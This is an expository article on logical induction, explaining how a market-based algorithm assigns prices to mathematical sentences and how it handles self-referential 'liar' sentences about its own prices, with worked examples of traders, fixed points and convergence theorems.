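# How logical inductors price sentences that refer to their own prices

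## What is a logical inductor, and how can a sentence refer to its own price?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises these numbers day by day. Each number is both a probability and a price. If a sentence is priced at 0.7, anyone may buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from its prices at limited risk. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced this criterion, proved that an algorithm can meet it, and derived many other properties from it.

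A rich enough language contains sentences about the algorithm's prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents. It is hard to see what that price could be, because a low price makes the sentence true and a high price makes it false. The sentence is related to the liar paradox, but it refers to its own price instead of its own truth.

### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

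Most uncertainty is about facts that somebody has not observed, such as how a coin landed in another room. But a person can also be uncertain only because a calculation takes effort, even though more thinking alone would settle the matter. Logicians call this logical uncertainty. For example, a person might know exactly which program a computer is running, and that it works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, without knowing the answer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the goal in such cases as graded confidence in a statement before any proof of it is available.

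Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable statements. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is provable, and it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every provable statement of arithmetic follows from every other. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a reasoner who obeys those laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits of π. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

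Any computable list of prices for all the sentences of arithmetic breaks the laws of probability somewhere. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines two ways of tying probabilities to logic. If every truth about the natural numbers must get probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If the requirement covers only provable sentences, a formula can define the probabilities, but no algorithm can compute them. Logical induction allows prices to break the laws on any given day, and requires only that nobody can keep profiting from the mistakes forever.

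### Prices, proofs and traders

The algorithm works with a base theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. On day n it issues a price list, in which P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ. Every price is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a single program computes the whole sequence of lists. The prices can be pictured as a very large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

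A deductive process runs alongside the prices and produces a growing list of theorems. D_n is the finite set of sentences proved by day n, and it contains every sentence in the earlier sets. In the standard example, D_n consists of all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters. The process is slow, but it lists only theorems of Γ and eventually lists every one.

A trader is a rule that produces an order for each day: how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. An order to buy three shares at 40 cents and sell two shares of another sentence at 30 cents costs 60 cents. The size of the order may depend on all prices up to and including the current day's, but only continuously, so that a very small change in a price cannot flip a large purchase into a large sale. (For sentences about prices, a great deal hangs on this restriction.)

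Before anybody knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's portfolio in every "world" that the proofs found so far have not ruled out. A world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences. On day n, they admit every world that respects the connectives "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A share is worth $1 in worlds where its sentence is true and nothing in the others.

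In their example, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Say the theorem first appears in the deductive process on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, which are still worthless in some admissible worlds, so its worst valuation is a loss of $4.50. On day 10 those worlds drop out. The trader now holds ten shares worth $1 each, for which it paid $5, so it is $5 ahead in every remaining world. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and its gain keeps growing by 50 cents a day without limit.

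This trader exploits the market. In general, write T_i for the trader's order on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(T_1 + … + T_n) for the value of everything it has accumulated by day n according to world W. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W admissible on day n, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion then takes one line:

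**A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.**

"Efficiently computable" means the trader can write down its order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so the limit on steps rises each day. For every deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market that meets the criterion.

The criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that are never proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "φ or ψ" is in the deductive process, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every admissible world, so the portfolio is worth at least $10. A market that kept offering these prices would fail the criterion, even though neither φ nor ψ ever pays out.

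Logical induction descends from the Dutch book arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The full test is too hard for any real reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can arrange a sure loss. Logical induction weakens the test by requiring the bookmaker to work in polynomial time and by allowing the reasoner to lose a finite amount.

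### Why the nth sentence on the nth day

Because the criterion allows finite losses, it guarantees nothing about the price of one sentence on one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to zero still leaves a logical inductor. A trader can make only a finite sum from one bad day, and exploitation requires gains without limit. There is also no computable function that can compute, for each theorem, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of 1. Such a function would yield a method for deciding which sentences are provable, and no such method exists.

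The results therefore concern infinite sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, .... A sequence is efficiently computable, or e.c., if some program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. Writing a sentence down can be much easier than finding out whether it is true. For example, let prg be a program that takes a number n, runs for a very long time and always ends by printing 0, 1 or 2. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write for any n, but the obvious way to check it is to run the program to the end.

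A typical theorem about logical inductors describes P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on the nth day. These prices lie along the diagonal of the spreadsheet. An e.c. sequence gives traders a new opportunity every day, so if an error kept recurring along the diagonal, some trader could profit from it without limit, which the criterion forbids. The same theorems also cover prices off the diagonal, because if a sequence is e.c., so are the sequences of its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. Applying a theorem to both shows that the inductor prices two new sentences a day well instead of one, and the same method works for any polynomial rate.

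### Provability induction

The basic theorem of this type is provability induction. If φ_1, φ_2, … is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of Γ, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows. If the sentences in the sequence are instead refutable in Γ, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

Suppose the price of φ_n on day n fell below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, gain at least 10 cents, and then repeat with the next theorem priced below 90 cents. It would never hold more than one unproved share, so it would never risk more than about a dollar, but its gains would have no limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way. The same reasoning works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar.

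The theorem is strong because, once n is large enough, the price of φ_n is close to 1 on day n itself, even if the proof is so long that the deductive process reaches it only ages later. For example, the inductor comes to price "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" near a dollar long before anyone could finish running the program, even if Γ cannot prove the general statement about all n. Garrabrant and colleagues liken this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The theorem puts no bound on how large n has to be before the pattern takes hold.

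Often a group of sentences obeys a provable rule although nobody can say which of its members are true. For each n, exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true. A sensible set of prices should add up to about $1, whatever the individual prices are. The affine form of provability induction secures this, along with every other constraint of the same general shape. For each day n, take a weighted sum of sentences plus a constant:

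A_n = c + a_1·φ_1 + … + a_k·φ_k

The constant, the weights and the sentences may all change with n. Write W(A_n) for the value of this sum when each sentence counts as 1 if it is true in world W and 0 if it is false. Write P_n(A_n) for its value when each sentence counts as its price on day n. Then:

if W(A_n) ≥ b for every n and every world W consistent with Γ, then lim inf P_n(A_n) ≥ b.

If a weighted sum of truth values never falls below b, then for any fixed margin, however small, the same weighted sum of prices is below b by at least that margin on only finitely many days. Corresponding statements hold for "at most b" and "exactly b". With c = 1 and weights of −1 on the three prg sentences, the sum is 0 in every consistent world, so the sum of the three prices approaches 1. The theorem also implies that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to nearly 1.

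The theorem requires that the sizes of the constant and the weights together stay under some fixed bound, and that a polynomial-time procedure can write the sum down. The weights may depend on the market's prices up to day n, as long as they do so continuously, which allows the theorem to apply to sentences about prices.

Continuity rules out a weight such as "1 if the price is above 80 cents, otherwise 0", which jumps at a single point. Garrabrant and colleagues put a ramp in its place, the continuous threshold indicator. For a small positive width δ,

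- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y,
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ,
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x > y + δ.

With y = 0.80 and δ = 0.05, Ind_δ(x > y) is 0 at any price up to 80 cents, 0.2 at 81 cents, 0.8 at 84 cents, and 1 from 85 cents up. Its mirror image, Ind_δ(x < y), is 0 from 80 cents up and rises to 1 as the price falls to 75 cents. A trader designed to buy when the price is under 80 cents can use Ind_δ(x < y) to set the size of its order, and at 79 cents it would buy a fifth of a share.

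### Prices in the limit

We can also follow the price of a single sentence φ from day to day, along one row of the spreadsheet instead of the diagonal. For every φ, this price converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If it kept swinging forever from below 40 cents to above 60, say, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents on every swing, while never holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability that the daily prices break. Every theorem of Γ has limiting price 1, and every sentence Γ refutes has limiting price 0. If Γ proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Together the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the consistent ways of settling what Γ leaves undecided. This is consistent with the result of Mercier and colleagues,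 because a program computes each day's prices, but no program can compute the coherent prices they approach.

### A sentence about its own price

The liar sentence is "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then its claim holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then its claim again holds, so it is true. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski used this reasoning to prove that a theory is inconsistent if it contains arithmetic and has a truth predicate T with the principle that each sentence φ is equivalent to "φ is true". Philosophers have proposed many ways out, most of which restrict either the truth predicate or the logic.

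To carry out the argument, Tarski needed a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself, and arithmetic has no word for "this". The diagonal lemma supplies a substitute. Every sentence has a code number, so a formula about numbers can serve as a formula about sentences. The lemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states it, is that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that the theory proves

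ψ ↔ F(⟨ψ⟩),

where ⟨ψ⟩ is the code number of ψ. Strictly speaking, ψ does not refer to itself. It is provably equivalent to a sentence that attributes the property F to ψ, and for mathematical purposes that is enough.

The lemma works for any property that the language of arithmetic can express. "Has a price below p on day n" is such a property because the prices are computable. For every computable function, a theory such as Peano arithmetic has a formula that describes the function, and from it the theory can prove the correct output for each input. One such function takes a day and a sentence and returns the sentence's price on that day. We can write its formula from a description of the pricing program, without running the program.

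So choose a threshold p, a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and apply the lemma to the formula "the sentence with code number x has a price below p on day n". The result is a sentence χ_n for which

Γ ⊢ χ_n ↔ (P_n(χ_n) < p),

where the sign ⊢ means "proves". This is the p-liar for day n. There is one for each day, and because the recipe is the same every time, the sequence χ_1, χ_2, … is e.c. The definition is not circular, either. The pricing program comes first and contains no mention of χ_n; it simply puts a price on every sentence, and χ_n is among them.

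Unlike the classical liar, the p-liar χ_n is an ordinary statement about the output of a program, of the same type as "prg(n) = 0". We can check whether it is true by running the pricing program up to day n and comparing the price of χ_n with p. The price is either below p or not, and Γ proves whichever is the case, so no contradiction arises. Tarski's argument doesn't apply because it needs a sentence whose truth depends on its own truth, whereas the truth of χ_n depends on its price, which can be wrong. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017), a shorter account of the theory, attributes the escape from paradox to allowing beliefs that are merely probable.

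Γ either proves or refutes each p-liar χ_n, so the price of χ_n goes to 1 or 0 as the days pass beyond n. The hard case is P_n(χ_n), the price of χ_n on day n, which is the day the sentence is about.

Let p be 0.8. The table sets out what would happen at various prices on day n.

| Price of χ_n on day n | Is χ_n true? | Value of a share | Who gains, per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | yes | $1 | buyer, 100 cents |
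| 60 cents | yes | $1 | buyer, 40 cents |
| 79 cents | yes | $1 | buyer, 21 cents |
| 80 cents | no | $0 | seller, 80 cents |
| 95 cents | no | $0 | seller, 95 cents |
| 100 cents | no | $0 | seller, 100 cents |

Every row contains an error. The sentence is false if the inductor is certain it is true, and true if the inductor is certain it is false. Prices in between are also wrong. A share priced below 80 cents is worth at least 20 cents more than it costs, and a share priced at 80 cents or more is worth nothing. Yet on every day n the inductor must price χ_n, as it does every other sentence, without giving any efficient trader an unlimited profit.

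## How can a market price a sentence that is true only if its price is low?

A logical inductor can price a p-liar because it sets prices from traders' orders, without determining whether the sentence is true. Each trader submits its order for the day as a function of that day's prices. The inductor then searches for prices at which the combined orders cannot make money. Such prices always exist if every order varies continuously with the prices.

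### A trader that leaves no clearing price

Suppose χ_n is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share of χ_n if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. Demand is the number of shares traders want to buy minus the number they want to sell, and a price clears the market if demand at that price is zero. Here demand is +1 at every price below 50 cents and jumps to −1 at 50 cents and above, so no price clears the market.

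This trader also gains at least 50 cents a share at every price, because it always bets against the market's error. There is a new 0.5-liar every day, so the trader could gain without limit at bounded risk by holding only one unsettled share at a time, like the trader in the argument for provability induction. If the rules allowed this trader, no market could be a logical inductor.

The continuity requirement excludes orders that jump at a particular price. Garrabrant and colleagues enforce it by restricting how a trader can write its order. The number of shares of each sentence must be a formula that combines fractions and prices using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by zero. These operations are all continuous, so every formula built from them is continuous too. A trader can therefore write the ramp Ind_δ, but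 not a jump.

The closest permitted version of the trader above has demand

Ind_0.01(x < 0.5) − Ind_0.01(x > 0.5),

where x is the price of χ_n. Its demand is +1 up to 49 cents, falls in a straight line to −1 at 51 cents, and is zero at 50 cents. At that price it trades nothing and gains nothing. The same is true of any continuous demand for a single sentence: if it is positive at one price and negative at another, it is zero somewhere in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders access to the prices only to a finite precision.

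*Logical Induction* also argues that "something like continuity" is necessary if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself, which leaves room for other rules that serve the same purpose. For example, *Market Logic I*, an essay on a related market model, lets an order be a range of quantities at some prices. A trader can then buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price above it, provided that at exactly 50 cents it accepts any quantity between the amount it would buy and the amount it would sell. The market can choose zero at that price. Neither rule allows a trader that insists on selling a full share at 50 cents and on buying one at any price below that.

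### The case of a single sentence

Part of this idea is older than logical induction. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer studied a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for an event and a sceptic bets against the forecast. The sceptic first announces a continuous function S, where S(x) is the number of shares it will buy if the forecast is x. The forecaster then chooses x. The event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the sceptic's money changes by S(x)·(y − x).

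The forecaster can always stop the sceptic from gaining. If S(x) is zero for some x, the forecaster announces that x, and the sceptic makes no bet. If S is never zero, it is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because it is continuous. If it is positive, the forecaster announces 1, so the sceptic pays $1 for shares that can never be worth more. If it is negative, the forecaster announces 0, and the sceptic sells shares for nothing.

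Vovk and colleagues apply this method to a sequence of events devised by the statistician Philip Dawid. Each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so it is in effect a 0.5-liar. Dawid used these events to show that no forecaster can be well calibrated on every sequence if the calibration test can separate forecasts just below 0.5 from forecasts of 0.5 or more. A forecaster using the method does pass continuous tests, and an observer who can read the forecasts only to a finite precision never detects a fault.

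*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that a forecaster can handle discontinuous bettors by choosing its forecasts at random. It derived this result from the continuous case by smoothing the bets. But randomness would not help with a p-liar, because the truth of the sentence depends on the price actually drawn. A trader who sees that price can still buy below the threshold, sell at or above it, and win every time.

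### The Fixed Point Lemma

A logical inductor can't price sentences one at a time, because the demand for one may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with their Fixed Point Lemma, which shows that for any order a trader can submit, there is a price list at which the order makes no profit in any world.

Let V be a possible price list for the day, and let d_φ(V) be the number of shares of φ that the order buys at those prices, with sales again counting as negative. Define a new price list, fix(V), by

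fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + d_φ(V))).

This function adds the demand for each sentence to its price, then changes any result above 1 to 1 and any result below 0 to 0. Prices rise where the trader buys and fall where it sells.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that every continuous function from a solid cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point fixed. The theorem applies to fix because an order mentions only finitely many sentences, so the prices of k sentences form a point in a k-dimensional cube. The cut-offs at 0 and 1 keep fix(V) inside that cube, and fix is continuous because the demand is continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues give this as their reason for restricting traders to continuous demand.

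So there is a price list V with fix(V) = V. For each sentence φ on this list:

- If V(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1, the demand for φ is zero, since any other demand would change the price.
- If V(φ) = 1, the trader may buy φ but does not sell it.
- If V(φ) = 0, the trader may sell φ but does not buy it.

The trader's profit in a world W is the sum, over all the sentences it trades, of

d_φ(V)·(W(φ) − V(φ)).

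No term in this sum can be positive. In the first case, the demand is zero. In the second, the trader pays $1 for something worth at most $1. In the third, the trader sells for $0 something worth at least $0. So the order makes no profit whichever sentences are true, even in worlds that contradict logic.

In an example with two sentences, a trader compares φ with its double negation, ¬¬φ. If φ costs x and ¬¬φ costs y, the trader buys y − x shares of φ and x − y shares of ¬¬φ, so it buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. Adding demand to price turns x into y and y into x, so fix swaps the two prices and leaves them unchanged only if they are equal. The market therefore has to give φ and ¬¬φ the same price, even though the procedure includes no rule that they are equivalent.

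Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the function fix is strange because it adds a number of shares to a price. Applying it repeatedly may also never settle on a price. For the 0.5-liar and the ramp trader above, start with a price of 30 cents. Demand is 1 share, so the next price is $1.30, cut off to $1. Demand is then −1, so the next price is $0, and the price alternates between $1 and $0 from then on. There is still a fixed point at 50 cents, but the inductor needs another way to find it.

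### From exact prices to computable ones

The inductor searches for prices by trying one list of fractions after another. It can't always find exact clearing prices this way, because they may be irrational. If the demand for a sentence at price x is 0.5 − x², for example, the only clearing price is the square root of one half. Garrabrant and colleagues' procedure, MarketMaker, therefore accepts an approximation, the first list at which the order for day n makes a profit of at most 2^−n dollars in every world.

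This search always ends. The trader's profit in its best world varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it is below 2^−n at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some of those prices are fractions. MarketMaker can also test each list, even though there are infinitely many worlds, because only the truth values of the k traded sentences affect the profit, which leaves at most 2^k cases to check. Any sentence that nobody trades gets a price of 0.

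Against these prices, the trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on. Its total gain stays below $1 in every world, so it does not exploit the market.

### Merging all the traders into one

MarketMaker defeats one trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use two more procedures, Budgeter and TradingFirm, to combine all the efficient traders into one.

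The construction begins with a list of all efficient traders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial time limit. If the program produces a valid order within the limit, the trader places that order for the day. Otherwise, it does nothing. Some traders on the list risk unlimited losses, which could outweigh the gains of the others. To prevent this, a procedure called Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and shrinks the trader's orders so that its total loss never exceeds b in any world the deductive process still allows. If an order could lose $3 and only $2 of the budget is left, Budgeter multiplies the order by 2/3. It doesn't change a trader that would never have lost as much as b.

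TradingFirm then adds up the traders' orders. It includes the kth trader from day k onward, once with each budget b = 1, 2, 3, ..., and multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. Its losses would have a limit, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter would never change its orders. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could cost TradingFirm at most $2. So TradingFirm would exploit the market as well.

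Each day, the algorithm computes TradingFirm's order from the earlier prices and gives it to MarketMaker, which sets the new prices. TradingFirm never gains as much as $1 from these prices, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### Pricing the 0.8-liar

Now let χ_n be the 0.8-liar again. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that only one or two traders are interested in it, and leave out the weights and budgets. The first, the ramp trader, has demand

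Ind_0.01(x < 0.8) − Ind_0.01(x > 0.8).

Between 79 and 81 cents this equals 100·(0.8 − x), which is zero only at x = 0.8. The market therefore clears at 80 cents, and χ_n is false because its price is not below 80 cents.

If a second trader always sells 0.3 shares, the total demand becomes 100·(0.8 − x) − 0.3, which is zero at x = 0.797. This price is below the threshold, so χ_n is true. If the second trader always buys 0.3 shares instead, the market clears at 0.803 and χ_n is false.

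| Second trader | Price of χ_n | Is χ_n true? | Ramp trader's gain | Second trader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 cents | no | 0 | – |
| Always sells 0.3 shares | 79.7 cents | yes | 6.1 cents | 6.1 cents |
| Always buys 0.3 shares | 80.3 cents | no | 24.1 cents | 24.1 cents |
| Always sells 1.5 shares | 0 cents | yes | $1 | $1.50 |

The last row shows the effect of the cut-off. The ramp trader never buys more than one share, so total demand is negative at every price and the market cannot clear. The price falls to 0, where the two traders together sell half a share and receive nothing for it, so they can't profit whether χ_n is true or false.

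MarketMaker never uses the truth value of χ_n. When it tests a price of 79.7 cents, it checks that the combined order makes no more than the permitted profit whether χ_n is true or false, even though χ_n cannot be false at that price. The meaning of χ_n affects the price only through the traders that respond to it and the theorems that Budgeter uses to determine which losses are still possible.

MarketMaker's approximation can also affect whether χ_n is true. With the ramp trader alone, on day 10, MarketMaker may accept any price between about 79.995 and 80.001 cents, because the trader's possible profit in that range is less than 2^−10 dollars. Some of these prices make χ_n true and others make it false. The price MarketMaker picks depends on the order in which it lists the fractions.

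In each of the two middle rows, the second trader loses because of its own effect on the price. A seller pushes the price below the threshold, which makes the sentence true, and a buyer pushes the price up, which makes it false. These losses soon use up the trader's budget. Suppose Budgeter allows the seller $1 and the ramp trader $5, and both trade with equal weight. Losing 6.1 cents a day, the seller runs out of money on day 17. The ramp trader can afford to hold the shares it has bought even if none of them has paid out by then. From day 18 it trades alone, and the price returns to about 80 cents.

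## Are the paradoxical sentences true, and can anyone predict which?

Every p-liar χ_n is either true or false, but its price on day n is little help in guessing which. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a theorem they call Paradox Resistance, that this price tends to p as n grows. When n is large, a 0.8-liar therefore costs almost exactly 80 cents on day n whether it is true or false.

Suppose the price were at least a cent below 80 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence would be true on all those days, so a trader could keep buying it for over 20 cents less than it is worth, holding at most one unsettled share at a time. If the price were at least a cent above 80 cents on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling it. Both traders can set the size of their orders with a ramp that starts at 80 cents, so the continuity requirement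 doesn't stop them. The same argument works for any margin smaller than a cent.

### The life of one liar

Traders can write down χ_n and start trading it long before day n. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, its price is 0 until trading in it starts.

Its price moves close to p well before day n. This follows from a theorem called Preemptive Learning. Take any e.c. sequence φ_1, φ_2, …, and let H_m be the highest price that φ_m reaches from day m onward (strictly, the least upper bound of those prices). Then

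lim inf P_m(φ_m) = lim inf H_m.

If every late φ_m is going to reach 80 cents at some time from day m onward, it already costs about 80 cents or more on day m. Similarly, if every late φ_m is going to drop to 80 cents at some time from day m onward, it already costs about 80 cents or less on day m.

Now let φ_m be χ_2m, the 0.8-liar for day 2m. On day 2m it costs about 80 cents. Its highest price from day m onward is therefore at least about 80 cents, and its lowest is at most about 80 cents. Together the two statements force P_m(χ_2m) towards 80 cents as m grows. If day 500 is late enough for the pattern to have taken hold, χ_1000 already costs about 80 cents on day 500. The argument also works for the liar about day m² or day 2^m. The reason is resale: a trader who could buy χ_2m for 75 cents on day m could sell it for about 80 cents on day 2m, without ever knowing whether it is true. (The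 more general theorem that present prices match expected future prices gives the same answer.)

The price comes much closer to p on day n than before it. Before day n, a trader who corrects a price that is a cent too low gains only a cent a share on average. On day n, a price even a millionth of a cent below 80 cents makes χ_n true, so a buyer gains 20 cents a share. A trader needs a very steep ramp to profit from such a small shortfall, and it can use any width that it can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of Paradox Resistance uses a ramp of width 1/n. The same reasoning with width 2^−n shows that, from some day on, the price of χ_n on day n lies within 2^−n of p.

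The price of χ_n on day n is on record by day n + 1, but traders still can't tell from it whether χ_n is true. Their orders can depend only continuously on that price, and it is too close to 80 cents for any continuous function they can write to tell whether it is above or below. They have to run the pricing program themselves to find out. If this takes f(n) steps, an efficient trader has time to do it by day f(n), so by then χ_n must cost nearly $1 if it is true and nearly nothing if it is false. Its price then tends to exactly $1 or $0.

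### How often the liars are true

Let F_n be the share of true sentences among χ_1, …, χ_n. What we know about F_n comes from a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Recurring Unbiasedness. It applies to any e.c. sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that Γ can each prove or refute. Write Thm(φ_i) for 1 if Γ proves φ_i and 0 if Γ refutes it. Choose weights w_1, w_2, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. The weights may depend continuously on the prices so far, and a polynomial-time procedure must be able to write down the formulas for them. Then the average error of the prices,

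[w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − Thm(φ_1)) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − Thm(φ_n))] / (w_1 + … + w_n),

has 0 as a limit point. This means that the average comes within any given margin of 0 on infinitely many days.

When every weight is 1, the average price of the p-liars tends to p, so p is a limit point of F_n, the share of them that are true. For p = 0.8, this share comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, so infinitely many 0.8-liars are true and infinitely many are false. If F_n converges, its limit is 0.8, but it might not converge.

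The proof first rules out F_n staying well above or well below 80%. Suppose F_n stayed above 85% from some day on. A trader could buy a small, equal fraction of a share in each new liar until it had bought one whole share. If the fractions are small enough, the trader buys so many liars that the earlier ones hardly affect F_n, so more than about 85% of its holding is in true sentences. It has paid about 80 cents for something worth at least about 85. It could wait for the deductive process to settle these sentences and then repeat the trade, so its gains would have no limit. If F_n stayed below 75%, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

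So F_n either repeatedly comes close to 80% from one side or keeps crossing it. If it keeps crossing, it must also come close to 80%, because the nth sentence changes F_n by at most 1/n, which eventually becomes smaller than any fixed gap.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a sequence in which the frequency of true sentences may never settle, even though the prices are sensible. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … members, and every sentence in the kth cluster states that the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that presumably nobody can work out these digits in time, so each sentence should be priced at 50 cents. Each new cluster makes up at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so at least 90% of the sentences have been true at the end of a true cluster, and at most 10% at the end of a false one. The frequency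 swings back and forth, passing through 50% on the way. Someone who compared the prices with the frequency only at the ends of clusters would find the prices badly wrong every time.

Recurring Unbiasedness does not rule out similar swings among the liar sentences. Traders learn whether χ_n is true only around day f(n), which may be much later than day n. A very long run of true liar sentences could therefore end before any efficient trader had learned that the first one was true.

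### Why a pattern cannot last

The weights in the theorem make it much stronger than a statement about the overall frequency. Suppose that the 0.8-liars were true on every day except the multiples of 5. Then F_n would converge to 80%, exactly the price. The inductor would also be well calibrated in the usual sense, because 80% of the sentences it priced at about 80 cents would be true. (Calibration is easy to fake. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner can improve its record by giving 80% to statements it is sure of.)

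But a trader can identify the multiples of 5 and give them weight 0, with weight 1 on all other days. On the selected days every sentence is true and costs about 80 cents, so the average error stays near −0.2. A trader that buys one share at a time on those days, as in the argument for provability induction, gains about 20 cents a round. No logical inductor allows this, so the pattern cannot continue forever.

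For an ordinary sequence, such as one about the outputs of an unrelated program, the inductor would raise its price on the selected days to nearly $1. It can't do this for the liar sentences, because traders who rely on the pattern push the price over the threshold, which makes false the sentences they expected to be true.

Sentences about the digits of π behave differently. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences φ_n pseudorandom with frequency p if the frequency of truth converges to p under every weighting of the kind described above, and they prove that P_n(φ_n) then tends to p. If nobody can efficiently predict the Ack(n, n)th digit of π, for example, the inductor comes to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. That price adjusts to a frequency that is a fact about π, whereas the threshold fixes the price of the liars, and their truth values have to fall so that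 no efficient trader can exploit it.

### Liars far enough apart

The frequency of truth does converge if we count only liars that are far enough apart. Let the selected days d_1 < d_2 < d_3 < … be easy to compute and spaced so that a program can settle each χ_{d_k} in a number of steps proportional to d_{k+1}, which means its truth is available by about day d_{k+1}. The Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem then implies that the share of true sentences among χ_{d_1}, …, χ_{d_k} tends to p as k grows.

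Such a selection can be extremely sparse. If settling χ_n took 2^n steps, suitable days would be 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next day's number would have 19,729 digits.

In the proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that starts with $1 and bets a fixed fraction of its wealth. On each selected day it buys, say, 0.02 shares for every dollar it has, and it sells them on the next selected day. By then the truth is computable, so the shares sell for nearly $1 or nearly nothing. At a price of 80 cents, the trader's wealth grows by 0.4% after each true sentence and shrinks by 1.6% after each false one. If 90% of the sentences were true, its wealth would double about every 350 bets. It can't lose more than its original dollar, because each bet is only a small fraction of what it has left.

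This trader avoids the problem that made Recurring Unbiasedness a weaker result, because each of its bets is settled before the next begins. In that earlier case, a trader might hold thousands of unsettled shares at once, and a favourable frequency could fall back before any of them paid out. If the frequency of truth repeatedly rose above 90%, even with returns to 80% in between, this trader's wealth would reach ever higher peaks without limit, which is enough to exploit the market. A matching trader that sells would exploit frequencies that repeatedly fell too low.

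### What more computing time can do

A deterministic program fixes every liar's truth value, and f(n) steps are enough to compute the nth one, so the liars are not random in any absolute sense. Efficient traders fail to predict χ_n on day n only because they don't have that many steps. Traders allowed a running time polynomial in f(n) instead of n could work out whether χ_n is true before placing their orders on day n. A market built to withstand these stronger traders would price the first market's liars correctly on day n, but it would have liars about its own prices that its traders could not predict.

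How much time counts as "enough" also depends on which days we look at. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows this by keeping only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n) of the original market. If the original market is a logical inductor, even traders whose running time is exponential in n can't exploit the thinned-out market.

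Suppose some trader exploited the thinned-out market while taking at most c·2^(n^c) steps to prepare its nth order, for some constant c. Then a second trader could place the first trader's nth order on day 2^(2^n) of the original market and do nothing on other days. Because 2^n eventually outgrows n^c, the day number 2^(2^n) eventually outgrows c·2^(n^c). The second trader would therefore run in time polynomial in the day number and make the same gains, which contradicts the fact that no efficient trader exploits the original market.

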